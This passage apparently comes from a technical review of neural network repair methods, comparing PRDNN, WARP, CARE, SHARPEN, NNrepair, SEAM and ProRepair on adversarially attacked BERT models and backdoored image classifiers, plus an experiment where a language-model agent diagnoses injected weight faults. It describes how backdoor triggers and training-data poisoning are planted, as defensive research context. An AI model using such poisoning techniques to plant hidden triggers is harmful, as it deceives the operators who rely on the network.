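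Repairing with both faulty samples makes the new weights −½ times the old ones. The repaired head then gives the opposite answer on every input, so it fixes the known errors but gets every previously correct input wrong. Repairing with the first faulty sample and the correct input avoids this, and in this example it also happens to fix the second faulty sample. This edit has length 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the smallest edit that fixes the first sample alone, so the smallest edit was not the least harmful.

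Measuring the size of the edit differently does not help. The smallest edit in the ℓ₁ norm is (0, 0.375), which lowers the gap of the second faulty sample to about −2.1 and still breaks the correct input. The smallest edit in the ℓ∞ norm is about (0.21, 0.21), which also leaves the second sample wrong and breaks the correct input.

When a network applies a ReLU just before the head, its features are never negative, so the inner product of any two inputs' features is never negative either. The smallest edit that fixes one faulty sample of class A therefore raises the gap of every other input or leaves it unchanged. This can help other faulty samples of class A, but any change it causes for inputs of class B pushes them towards the wrong answer.

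The formula also applies to hidden layers in PRDNN's two-channel network if v is the gradient of the gap with respect to the edited layer's weights. It does not cover repairs that change the feature extractor and keep the head, which Ma and colleagues favour because large edits to the last layers shift the whole set of features that lead to a correct answer.

### Adding more samples and protecting correct answers

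*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts both kinds of constraint from the example into a repair method for language models and measures how the results change with the number of samples. The method is used to repair DistilBERT and BERT, two Transformer networks that classify text. In the SST-2 task, the network decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and in the RTE task, it decides whether one statement follows from another. The faulty samples are texts altered slightly, with one of six attack methods, to change a network's answer but not the meaning. The generalisation rate comes from a separate set of texts altered with the same six methods, 1,207 for SST-2 and 222 for RTE, so it does not cover new kinds of attack.

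WARP edits the layer just before the head, which has 768 × 768 weights. An activation function follows this layer, so the logit gap is not linear in the edit. Where PRDNN freezes the activations, WARP approximates the gap by a straight line at the current weights, solves for an edit, and repeats from the new weights. Each round solves a quadratic program, which has linear constraints but a squared term in its objective:

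minimise (ρ/2)‖β‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ

subject to aᵢ·β + ξᵢ ≥ 1.0 − gapᵢ for every faulty sample i

and pⱼ·β ≥ 0.3 − gapⱼ for every input j in the remain set

β contains the unknowns that determine the edit, and aᵢ and pⱼ contain the rates at which each gap changes with them. The remain set contains inputs whose answers the repair should not change. Each ξᵢ is zero or positive and lets a faulty sample miss its target in that round, with a penalty set by λ, while ρ sets the penalty for a large edit. Since aᵢ contains the layer's input vᵢ as a factor, a correction for one text again affects another through the inner product of their inputs to the layer.

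Hsu and colleagues chose this layer because the head of a two-class model has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, which makes it hard to satisfy many constraints at once. By default, however, WARP restricts each edit to two directions in the layer's output. Their formula then gives 1,536 unknowns per round, the same number as in the head, although they report 3,072. WARP recomputes the two directions after each round, so the edits together can change the output in more directions than any single edit can.

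Before the repair, a short round of fine-tuning on eight other texts makes the gap more responsive to edits. This step hardly changes the generalisation rate, except for BERT on RTE, where the rate rises from 39.3% to 42.8%. The repair takes four to six rounds and 9 to 77 seconds.

The algorithm counts as converged only after checking that every faulty sample has a gap of at least 1.0 in the actual network. It converged for all four combinations of model and task. For the remain set, the constraints apply to the straight-line approximation, and a few gaps ended up slightly too small, with 2 of 800 for DistilBERT on SST-2 and 14 of 800 for BERT. The network still classified all of those inputs correctly.

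A third guarantee gives each repaired sample a radius within which the answer cannot change. The radius is the gap divided by 2L, where L is an upper limit on how fast the gap can change as the layer's input v moves. Point repair usually offers no such radius, but this one is too small to cover new attacks. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the median distance from an unseen attack to the nearest repaired sample was 36.9 times the certified radius. Only 5 of the 1,207 attacks were within 20 times the radius, and the repaired network classified all five correctly. Its accuracy was 74.5% on attacks at 30 to 35 times the radius and 46.8% on those beyond 50 times. This decline fits the inner-product argument, but Hsu and colleagues do not give the accuracy at each distance before repair, so it could partly reflect harder texts farther away.

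### What happens as the repair set grows

The table shows DistilBERT's results with a remain set of 800 texts for SST-2 and 200 for RTE. "Ordinary accuracy" is accuracy on held-out, unaltered texts. It starts at 100% because Hsu and colleagues kept only texts that the network classified correctly before the quadratic program ran.

| Faulty samples | SST-2 generalisation rate | SST-2 ordinary accuracy | RTE generalisation rate | RTE ordinary accuracy |
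|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 100% | 37.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 33.2% | 97.9% | 36.4% | 94.2% |
| 25 | 51.0% | 96.2% | 39.2% | 87.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 93.2% | – | – |
| 75 | 65.6% | 92.5% | – | – |
| All (108 for SST-2, 47 for RTE) | 69.0% | 91.4% | 44.1% | 83.8% |

On SST-2, repairing the network with ten samples corrects all ten but leaves two thirds of unseen attacks uncorrected. More samples help a great deal, but with diminishing returns. Each of the first 25 adds about 1.2 points to the generalisation rate, while each of the last 33 adds about 0.1. The accuracy loss grows from 2.1 to 8.6 points over the same range. BERT's generalisation rate rises similarly, from 29.2% with 10 samples to 64.7% with 105.

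Repair works much less well on RTE. With ten samples, accuracy on unseen attacks falls from 37.7% to 36.4% for DistilBERT and from 42.8% to 38.2% for BERT. The full repair sets raise it to 44.1% and 47.9%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers. RTE's smaller repair sets do not fully explain this, because 50 samples were enough to reach about 60% on SST-2. RTE failures may have less in common with one another, but the experiment does not test this.

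The SST-2 accuracy figures also do not show how much accuracy the network lost on film reviews, because the ordinary texts, like those in the remain set, are from Yelp, a site for reviews of businesses.

Image repairs can show the same trade-off. Tao and colleagues repaired their Hardswish digit classifier with a single foggy digit, and its accuracy rose by only 5.5 points on 9,000 unseen foggy digits and fell by 0.3 points on clean digits. Using 100 foggy digits raised accuracy on foggy digits by 25.4 points but lowered it on clean digits by almost as much.

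### The inputs that a repair must leave unchanged

Hsu and colleagues also varied the size of the remain set, keeping all 108 faulty samples for DistilBERT on SST-2:

| Texts in remain set | Generalisation rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 76.9% | 52.9% |
| 200 | 72.0% | 79.8% |
| 400 | 70.3% | 86.5% |
| 800 | 69.0% | 91.4% |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 95.8% |

The network in the first row has the best generalisation rate but is useless on ordinary text. Its accuracy of 0.8% on a two-class task is far worse than guessing, and means that the network now reverses its old answer on nearly every ordinary text. The generalisation rate is consistent with this. Before the quadratic program, the network was right on 20.9% of the unseen attacks, so reversing every answer would make it right on 79.1%, almost exactly the 79.5% in the table. Because a repair set contains only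 errors, a network in a two-class task can correct all of them by reversing every answer, as the head with weights (0.14, 0.02) did.

The remain set prevents this. WARP requires only that the network keep its current answers on the texts in that set, so it does not need correct labels for them, and an operator with few faulty samples may still have plenty of ordinary text. WARP would also preserve any wrong answers the network already gives on those texts. Hsu and colleagues avoided that problem by including only texts that the network classified correctly.

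Protecting more texts reduces generalisation somewhat, but using more faulty samples as well can improve both generalisation and ordinary accuracy. With 50 faulty samples and 800 protected texts, the generalisation rate was 60.5% and ordinary accuracy was 93.2%. With 108 faulty samples and 2,400 protected texts, they rose to 64.3% and 95.8%.

Because of this trade-off, comparing generalisation rates alone would overstate WARP's advantage. Full fine-tuning on the same 108 faulty samples and 800 other texts corrected the entire repair set, but its generalisation rate was only 50.2% and its ordinary accuracy 93.6%. Hsu and colleagues also applied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, to the layer that WARP edits. LoRA corrected 75.9% of the repair set and 56.7% of unseen attacks, and kept ordinary accuracy at 97.5%. WARP corrected 69.0% of unseen attacks, 12.3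 points more than LoRA, but its ordinary accuracy was 6.1 points lower. With 2,400 protected texts, WARP's lead on attacks shrinks to 7.6 points and its deficit on ordinary text to 1.7, though LoRA had only 800 such texts to train on.

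## Finding the responsible neurons and changing only those

WARP, like the linear-programming methods, works on a whole layer, and the solver determines which of its weights change. Fault localisation first ranks neurons or weights by how much they contribute to the failure, and the repair then changes only the highest-ranked ones. Software engineers likewise find the faulty lines of a program before rewriting them. With fewer neurons or weights to change, the search for a repair has far fewer unknowns, so it can cover several layers at once and the problem no longer has to be linear. Leaving the others unchanged should also help preserve the network's correct behaviour.

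### Measuring a neuron's effect by intervention

A neuron may be active on every triggered image without contributing to the wrong answer, for instance because its outgoing weights are close to zero. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* introduces CARE, a tool that measures a neuron's contribution by changing its value and observing the result.

CARE treats the network as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and the functions that compute each variable from its direct causes. Researchers in most sciences have to work out these functions from data, but in a neural network they are already known, because each neuron is computed directly from the neurons in the layer before it.

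An intervention, written do(x = β), sets neuron x to the value β regardless of its inputs and lets the later layers compute as usual. CARE scores the neuron by the average misbehaviour y that results:

E[y | do(x = β)]

The value y is the network's score for the attacker's class in the case of a backdoor, and its score for the output the rule requires in the case of a safety property. CARE estimates the average of y by running sampled inputs through the network while holding the neuron at β. Subtracting the network's ordinary average would give the size of the neuron's effect, but it would not change the ranking because that average is the same for every neuron.

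The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of neurons. For a network of 139 neurons that predicts people's incomes, CARE took two minutes with 12,400 samples. It then keeps the top 10% of neurons, or 13 in this network.

### Adjusting the weights with a particle swarm

CARE changes the weights of the chosen neurons by particle swarm optimisation. Each of 20 particles is one complete set of values for those weights. In every round, a particle at position x with velocity v moves as follows:

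v ← 0.8v + R₁(p − x) + R₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

Here p is the best position that this particle has found so far, g is the best that any particle has found, and R₁ and R₂ are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The best position is the one with the lowest value of

(1 − α) × misbehaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

CARE measures misbehaviour as the attack success rate for backdoors and as the share of sampled inputs that violate the rule for safety properties. The backdoor experiments set α to 0.2, so a one-point fall in the attack success rate offsets a four-point loss in accuracy. The search stops when the network meets the property, after ten rounds without improvement, or after 100 rounds. CARE rejects the result if accuracy has dropped by more than three points.

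The swarm uses only the value of this objective, not its derivatives. This is useful because an attack success rate changes in jumps as individual images switch class, so it has no informative gradient. However, the published description is incomplete, because it starts every particle at the original weights with zero velocity. x, p and g would then be the same point, every term in the update would be zero, and the swarm would never move, so the program must spread the particles out in some way.

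### What CARE achieved, and with what data

In the backdoor experiments, an existing technique reconstructed an approximate trigger from the network, and CARE added it to the test set images. CARE therefore did not need the real trigger, a white square of 4 × 4 pixels. It edited only the dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Each repair took eight or nine minutes on a dual-core machine.

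| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.08% | 0% | 96.57% | 96.54% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.68% | under 1% | 99.09% | 98.69% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 99.77% | 0.07% | 91.36% | 91.99% |

These reductions are large, but they are not evidence of generalisation, because the results come from the same test images and reconstructed trigger on which the search minimises attack success.

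The 0.07% rate for Fashion-MNIST is also suspiciously low. The experiment reportedly adds the trigger to every test image, including the 10% that truly belong to the attacker's class. Either the experiment actually left those images out, or the repaired network now misclassifies nearly all of them.

For safety properties, CARE repaired three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each against one rule. On 10,000 counterexamples per network, the violation rate fell from 100% to 0.65%, 0% and 0.01%. The repaired networks also made no errors on the 10,000 inputs that the original networks had handled correctly. On the same networks, CARE reduced violations by 99.6% on average, compared with 97.4% for PRDNN. Even the 0% result doesn't prove that the network follows its rule across the whole region, because it was measured on a sample.

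Both experiments also used thousands of inputs, far more than the hundred or fewer faulty samples that an operator is likely to have.

### Other ways to choose what to edit

*Arachne* (2019) ranks individual weights instead of neurons. *NeuRecover* (2022), which builds on the method, describes the ranking as combining the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight and the output that the weight helps produce in the forward pass. A weight ranks high if changing it would reduce the error and it helps produce a large output. Arachne then adjusts the selected weights with a particle swarm, as CARE later did. The main difference from CARE is that a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, whereas CARE's intervention can move a neuron far from its current value.

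*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) looks for neurons that are on when they should be off, or the reverse. For each class, it uses decision trees to learn a pattern of on and off neurons shared by correctly classified inputs. In a small example, the pattern for class 0 has the second layer's first neuron off and its second neuron on. A misclassified input of class 0 turns both on, so the first neuron is the likely fault. The weighted sum entering that neuron is 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 × 2.75 = 0.875. The method scores each incoming connection by the average strength of its signal on misclassified inputs minus the average on correctly classified ones, and picks the connection with weight −1.5. A constraint solver then looks for a change δ to this weight that makes the sum zero or less on the misclassified input and keeps the neuron off for correctly classified inputs of class 0. It returns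 δ = −0.4, which lowers the sum to −0.225 and corrects the classification.

NNrepair can also edit the last layer, using only five failing and five passing images per class, plus some ordinary images. On a backdoored digit classifier, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 10.4% to 55.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.1 points. Editing the layer before the last, where activation patterns guide the choice of neurons, added only 1.8 points on triggered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best repair raised accuracy by 3.8 points, from 15.9%.

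I-REPAIR (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) is a method for repairing misclassifications with limited data. According to Sun and colleagues, it finds the neurons with the most influence on the errors and changes them by gradient descent. Because each step follows the slope of the loss, the method requires a loss with a useful gradient but not a swarm of candidates.

VeRe uses formal verification to guide its repairs. A verifier computes upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a whole range of values, which a gradient at one point cannot provide. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) describes an earlier, related method that alternates between verification and repair. When the verifier finds a counterexample, this method computes how strongly each neuron affects the violation, tunes the weights of the neuron with the largest gradient, and verifies the network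 again.

### Sharing the blame between neurons

Scoring neurons one at a time gives unclear results when they act together. Take two neurons, A and B, whose outputs a and b are 0 on a clean image and 1 on a triggered one. A later neuron combines them into a score for the attacker's class:

score = 10 × ReLU(1.2a + 0.8b − 1)

| Neurons with their triggered value | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
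| A only | 2 |
| B only | 0 |
| Both | 10 |

If we start from the clean image, switching on A alone adds 2 to the score and switching on B alone adds nothing, so B does not appear responsible. If we start from the triggered image, switching off A removes 10 and switching off B removes 8. These effects add up to 18, although the whole score is 10.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, resolves this by averaging a neuron's added effect over every order in which the neurons could be switched on. Two neurons have only two possible orders:

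φ(A) = ½(2 − 0) + ½(10 − 0) = 6

φ(B) = ½(0 − 0) + ½(10 − 2) = 4

The values add up to 10, the full effect of the trigger, and B now receives a substantial share. However, an exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires the score for every subset of neurons, and 20 neurons already have more than a million subsets.

### SHARPEN

SHARPEN, the tool of Sun and colleagues, uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. It replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear ones, based on how activations differ from those on a set of reference images, and gets all the values in a single backward pass. For a backdoor, SHARPEN runs the same triggered image through the attacked network and through a clean one, and scores each neuron by

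|φ in the attacked network − φ in the clean network|

A neuron that matters equally in both networks scores zero. SHARPEN averages these scores over each layer to find the most suspicious layers, then picks the top K neurons within them. In a convolutional layer, where a small filter slides across the image, SHARPEN traces a suspicious activation back to the filter and then to the filter weights that contributed most. In one attacked VGG16 network, the last two layers scored highest, and Sun and colleagues also selected two late convolutional layers.

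The clean network in these experiments made localisation unusually easy. Sun and colleagues created each backdoor by training a fully trained network for ten more epochs with triggered images. The clean version is the same network before this extra training, so most differences between the two come from the attack.

For the edit, SHARPEN uses the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). The algorithm draws a batch of candidate weight changes from a normal distribution, ranks them, shifts the distribution towards the better ones, and repeats. Its covariance matrix records which weights tend to change together in good candidates. This helps when, for example, raising one weight is useful only if another falls. The ranking combines four quantities:

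- how much of the original failure remains
- the loss of accuracy on clean inputs
- the distance between the repaired network's activations on triggered images and the original network's activations on clean images
- the squared size of the weight change

SHARPEN repaired each backdoor using 1,000 test images and measured attack success on the rest of the test set. This separation makes its results better evidence of generalisation than CARE's. But 1,000 images is ten times the most an operator would usually have.

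Sun and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of trigger: a visible patch, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image. Their score is the percentage fall in attack success plus the percentage change in accuracy, so a repair that also raises accuracy can score above 100. One baseline, INNER, finds faulty neurons and then optimises them. It finds them with interpretability probes, which test what information a part of the network carries. The table gives average scores over the three triggers.

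| Method | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, GTSRB | VGG16, ImageNet10 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | 97.8 | 104.6 | 86.6 | 80 s |
| APRNN | 93.2 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 650 s |
| CARE | 92.2 | 90.1 | −1.4 | 13,655 s |
| INNER | 82.4 | 94.0 | 75.4 | 486 s |

SHARPEN has a better average than every other method, including I-REPAIR, on all three networks. Its headline lead of 10.56 points over INNER is for ResNet18 only. On the other two networks, it leads the best competitor, APRNN, by 4.6 and 3.5 points.

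The figure for INNER also contains an error. INNER reportedly raised accuracy by 19.86% for the patch trigger on ResNet18, but the network started at 86.89%, so it would have ended above 100%. The error inflates INNER's result, so SHARPEN's real lead on that network is probably larger than reported.

Combining the two percentages into one score can hide important differences. For the patch trigger on VGG16, SHARPEN cut attack success by 99.8% and accuracy by 11.3%, while APRNN cut them by 88.2% and 0.1%. Their scores are 88.5 and 88.1, but an operator would have good reason to prefer one over the other. SAU, which retrains the network to unlearn the backdoor, scored higher than both in the same test, at 91.6.

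CARE's failure on VGG16 shows how slow single-neuron interventions become. Localisation took more than nine hours and the search another hour and a half, whereas SHARPEN took three minutes. CARE also hardly changed attack success.

### An agent that has to find the fault itself

All of these methods start with a known failure. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language-model agent could also detect if anything was wrong. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a vision model's weights, a few hundred labelled and unlabelled images, and up to 50 calls to a tool that runs the model. The agent could edit any weight but could not use gradients or see a correct copy of the model. Except in one round, they did not tell it whether there was a fault.

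The injected faults imitated mistakes engineers make when moving a model to a new system, rather than backdoors. They included faults such as reversed colour channels, rotated images, flipped filters, shuffled channels, noise written over some weights, and box coordinates in the wrong order. For each fault, there was an edit that restored the model completely or almost completely. Li and colleagues counted a model as repaired if the edit recovered at least 80% of the lost performance.

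| Experiment | Faulty models repaired | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, agent told that a fault exists | 41 of 42 | 1 |
| Classification, agent not told | 14 of 24 | 4 |
| Repeat on a Vision Transformer, with and without reference data | 12 of 24 | 4 |
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | 49 of 57 | 0 |
| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 12 |

The agent left all 21 fault-free models unedited. In four runs, it mistook a normal property of the weights for damage and reported a fault that did not exist. It edited the supposed fault in only one of those runs, and the edit did not affect performance.

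An agent can find some faults from the weights alone. In one test, Li and colleagues added 6 to the bias for "background" in the detector's classifier. During training with the usual loss, the gradient for the bias of class k is the predicted probability of k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. These gradients add up to zero because the probabilities add up to 1, so ordinary gradient descent keeps the sum of the biases close to its starting value, which is near zero. In two of the three runs, the agent noticed that the biases added up to 6.03, found that the excess was all in the background entry, and subtracted it.

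The agent usually failed because it misdiagnosed the fault. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs in which it correctly identified both the type and location of the fault, and in none of the runs in which its diagnosis was wrong. Eleven of the twelve missed faults were in rounds where the agent did not know whether a fault existed, and all twelve were in models without a reliable record of their normal activations. ResNet-50 stores each channel's mean and variance from training, so a fault shows up at the first layer where the measured values differ from the stored ones. The Vision Transformer has no such record. When Li and colleagues supplied one, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty transformers and missed no faults, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without it.

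An agent is not always necessary. Li and colleagues later wrote an ordinary script that tested for the known types of fault, and it repaired 30 of 48 segmentation and detection models, compared with 33 for the agent. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. The script would presumably have done better with a test for each new type, but someone would have had to think of those tests first.

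### Does a fault sit in a few neurons?

The best evidence for localisation comes from experiments that keep the optimiser the same and change only the choice of neurons. The table shows how much each choice reduced attack success or safety violations in CARE's experiments. The gradient and random versions edited as many neurons as CARE did.

| Repair | CARE's choice | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random | All weights |
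|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, GTSRB | 100% | 2% | 1% | 39% |
| Backdoor, MNIST | 99% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 70% | 9% | 17% |
| Safety, first network | 99% | 0% | 2% | 57% |
| Safety, second network | 100% | 93% | 64% | 75% |
| Safety, third network | 100% | 14% | 7% | 91% |

Sun and colleagues found an even sharper contrast for a backdoor in VGG13. Editing SHARPEN's top-ranked neurons cut attack success by 99.1%, while editing random or bottom-ranked ones cut it by about half a percent or less.

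These results show that the choice of neurons matters a great deal, but not that the fault was in the chosen neurons. A repair late in the network can cancel a fault that begins much earlier. This is a particular concern with SHARPEN's finding that the last two layers were the most suspicious. Any change to the answer has to pass through those layers, so their activations would differ between the clean and attacked networks no matter where the network first detects the trigger.

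The column for all weights is also weaker evidence against wider edits than it looks. That search had about ten times as many neurons to adjust as CARE's, but no more time. Its poor results show that swarm search performs poorly with so many unknowns, but they do not rule out a wider edit.

The results differed for fairness repairs, which aim to reduce the gap between groups, such as racial groups, in how often the network predicts a favourable outcome. On the income network, changing randomly chosen neurons reduced the racial gap by 99.5%, compared with 72.2% for CARE, but it lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 3.2 for CARE. Many sets of neurons could apparently be changed to correct this failure, and localisation was useful mainly for limiting the damage to other predictions.

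Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, question the premise more generally. They argue that a wrong prediction comes from a combination of the network's structure, the input data and interactions among neurons, and not from a single faulty part. A small change to the two-neuron example shows why this can defeat a repair. Suppose that either neuron is now enough to activate the backdoor:

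score = 10 − 10 × ReLU(1 − a − b)

The score is 10 if neuron A, neuron B or both are on. On a triggered image, switching off either one alone doesn't change the score, so a test that removes one neuron at a time would miss both. Each has a Shapley value of 5, which correctly shows that both are involved. But if 100 neurons were interchangeable in this way, each would have a value of only 0.1, and switching off the top 20 would leave 80 that could each activate the backdoor.

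Editing more neurons makes the search harder. SHARPEN's score on the VGG13 backdoor was highest with K = 20 and declined at larger values. Neither CARE's experiments nor SHARPEN's included natural corruptions such as fog or blur, which may well affect many more features than a small backdoor patch in one corner of the image.

A fault that affects many weights can still be easy to repair if those weights changed in a regular way. In one of the segmentation experiments, Li and colleagues flipped every filter in six convolutional layers, which moved more than three million weights, so a list of 20 neurons could not have covered the damage. But the agent recognised the pattern in all three runs, and flipping the filters back and re-estimating the stored activation statistics recovered between 89% and 99% of the lost performance.

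## Repairing a backdoor from fifty triggered images

CARE and SHARPEN both used a thousand or more images to repair a backdoor. ProRepair, Ma and colleagues' tool, starts from 50 triggered images with their correct labels. The operator has full access to a network from an outside supplier, but has no clean images and knows only what the 50 images show about the trigger.

### Leaving the classifier head alone

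PRDNN and APRNN edit the last layers of a network, called the head. Ma and colleagues object that this changes decisions about every input. The preimage of a class is the set of features that the head assigns to that class, and a large edit to the head shifts the borders of all the preimages at once. In one backdoor repair, APRNN left every image's features unchanged but distorted the preimages so much that accuracy fell by about 40 points.

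ProRepair keeps the head h fixed and edits the feature extractor g so that the features of each triggered image move into the preimage of its correct class. The head contains only the last one or two activation layers, depending on the network's size, so the extractor is most of the network. In the same case, accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

Editing the extractor can reduce accuracy even with a fixed head, because clean images pass through the same extractor and the edit can push their features out of the right preimage. WARP guards against this with its remain set, but ProRepair has no clean images and its objective includes no term for them. The damage should still be small if the original extractor places the features of most clean images well inside their preimages, because small shifts would then leave the predictions unchanged. Training also starts from the original weights and stops as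 soon as all 50 images are classified correctly, which should limit the shifts. This argument is reasonable but not a proof, so the case for editing the extractor depends on the measured accuracy.

The best place to correct a trigger may also depend on the attack. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) uses 100 pairs of images with and without the trigger to estimate the shift it causes in a network's activations, then subtracts that shift while the network runs. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, this worked best at point 2 in the network and poorly at points 0 and 1. The method does not edit weights, so this is indirect evidence that ProRepair's rule, which sets the border between extractor and head by network size alone, may not suit every trigger.

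### Finding a box of safe features

Computing a whole preimage exactly is intractable, but ProRepair needs only a small part of it, near the image's current features. It searches for a box with centre c and radius r, which contains every feature list v whose coordinates are each within r of the corresponding coordinate of c. In the backdoor experiments, r is 0.5.

The head is right about v when the logit of the correct class y is at least as high as that of every other class j:

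gapⱼ(v) = h(v)_y − h(v)ⱼ ≥ 0

The first box is centred on the triggered image's current features. A verification program called auto-LiRPA then finds, for each gap, a linear function that is never above the gap anywhere in the box:

αⱼ·v + βⱼ ≤ gapⱼ(v)

To do this, it replaces each ReLU that could be either on or off in the box with one straight line above it and one below. The lowest value of the linear function in the box is

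mⱼ = αⱼ·c + βⱼ − r‖αⱼ‖₁

where ‖αⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in αⱼ. If every mⱼ is zero or more, the head gives the right class throughout the box, and the search ends. Otherwise, ProRepair adds up the αⱼ of the classes with a negative mⱼ and moves each coordinate of the centre by r in the direction that raises the sum:

c ← c + r sign(Σ αⱼ)

It then computes new bounds for the new box and repeats these steps up to a set limit.

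Take a head that receives a single feature v, and suppose the gap between "stop" and "speed limit" is 0.3 − 2 ReLU(v). A triggered stop sign has v = 1, so its gap is −1.7 and the network answers "speed limit". The search goes as follows:

| Centre | Box | Gap at the centre | Lower bound on the gap in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
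| −0.5 | −1 to 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At v = 0 the answer is right, and a gradient search for a single good point would have stopped there or slightly earlier. But the box around 0 extends to 0.5, where the answer is wrong. In this box the line above the ReLU is 0.5v + 0.25, so the linear bound is −0.2 − v. Following its slope moves the centre to −0.5, where the ReLU is off throughout the box and the gap is 0.3 everywhere.

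### Training the extractor and checking the result

Once each of the 50 images has a box, ProRepair trains the extractor by gradient descent to minimise the average distance between the images' features and the centres of their boxes:

L = (1/50) Σ ‖g′(xᵢ) − cᵢ‖₂

Minimising the distance to the nearest point of the box might seem more natural, since any point in the box will do. Ma and colleagues avoid this because the distance and its gradient shrink quickly near the surface, so training could stall just outside. The distance to the centre is still at least r there. They prove that the two distances are related, with d as the distance to the box and s as the number of features:

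d ≤ ‖g′(x) − c‖₂ ≤ d + r√s

They also prove that if ‖g′(x) − c‖₂ ≤ r, the repaired network classifies x correctly. No coordinate of g′(x) can be further from the centre c than the total distance, so the features are inside the box, where the head always classifies correctly.

Features can be inside the box without meeting this condition. With 400 features and r = 0.5, a corner of the box is a distance of 10 from the centre. ProRepair therefore runs the 50 images through the network in every round and stops when all the answers are right, rather than waiting for the distance to fall below r. It reports failure if it cannot find a box for one of the images or if training reaches its limit first.

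For single images, the final guarantee amounts to running the network on all 50 and checking its answers. An operator could check ordinary fine-tuning in the same way. PRDNN's guarantee is stronger in one respect, because a failure by PRDNN, unlike one by ProRepair, can prove that no edit to the chosen layer would work. The boxes are useful mainly because they give the training a better target.

### The test networks and the rival methods

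Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in 24 networks, one for each combination of two architectures, four datasets and three triggers. The architectures were ResNet18 and VGG11, except on CIFAR-100, where VGG16 replaced VGG11. The datasets were SVHN (photographs of house numbers), GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The BadNets trigger was a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the bottom right corner. Blend mixed a fixed pattern of random noise into the whole image at 20% strength, and TrojanNN added a watermark. Each attack poisoned 10% of the training images.

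For every network, the researchers added the trigger to the test images and set 1,000 of them aside. They drew the 50 faulty samples from these and measured the generalisation rate on the rest. This tests the repair on new photographs, so it is harder than Tao and colleagues' fog experiment, which reused the same photographs at other fog densities. But every image carries the trigger in the same digital form, so the results provide little evidence about whether the repair would work on a sticker seen from another angle or in poor light.

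PRDNN and APRNN received the same 50 images. I-REPAIR and a backdoor-removal method called SEAM also received clean images amounting to 1% of the training set, or 500 for CIFAR-10. Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio say in *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (2022) that I-REPAIR assumes no access to the training set, but Ma and colleagues list it as needing extra clean data.

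*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents SEAM, a method for an operator who has some clean images but no triggered ones. Fine-tuning on clean images alone hardly changes a backdoored network, because the network already classifies them correctly and the loss is small. SEAM therefore makes the network forget first. It assigns random wrong labels to a few clean images, changing the labels every epoch, and trains until accuracy on those images drops below a threshold (20% for ten classes). It then trains on other clean images with correct labels until accuracy on them reaches 97% of its original value.

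In a test on CIFAR-10, SEAM's forgetting step reduced both ordinary accuracy and attack success to almost zero. The recovery step restores ordinary accuracy because its images resemble those the network will process in use, but it doesn't restore the backdoor because none of the images contain the trigger. Zhu and colleagues found that forgetting mostly changes the layers near the output and preserves many early features, which makes recovery fast. ProRepair leaves those later layers unchanged.

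### What the fifty images achieved

The table gives the results for ResNet18 on traffic signs with the Blend trigger.

| Method | Images corrected, out of 50 | Ordinary accuracy | Generalisation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0 | 98.5% | 1.2% | – |
| ProRepair | 50 | 97.16% | 89.77% | 1.3 s |
| PRDNN | 50 | 62.00% | 9.83% | 5.3 h |
| APRNN | 50 | 58.45% | 6.55% | 23 min |
| SEAM | 47 | 77.82% | 59.21% | 1.9 s |
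| I-REPAIR | 10 | 93.02% | 7.17% | 4.1 s |

PRDNN and APRNN met their specifications in full, but the networks they produced misclassified over 90% of new triggered signs and about 40% of clean ones. All three repairs would have looked equally successful to an operator who checked only the 50 images.

Averaging the results over all 24 networks gives a similar ranking:

| Method | Share of the 50 images corrected | Accuracy loss (points) | Generalisation rate |
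|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 100% | 1.9 | 72.8% |
| SEAM | 75.9% | 32.8 | 35.2% |
| I-REPAIR | 34.8% | 7.0 | 19.5% |
| PRDNN (21 networks) | 100% | 42.3 | 18.1% |
| APRNN (22 networks) | 100% | 35.2 | 15.9% |

The average before repair was 5.9%, mostly from triggered images that really belonged to the attacker's class. PRDNN ran out of memory on three networks, and APRNN found no solution for two. ProRepair took at most 2.3 seconds.

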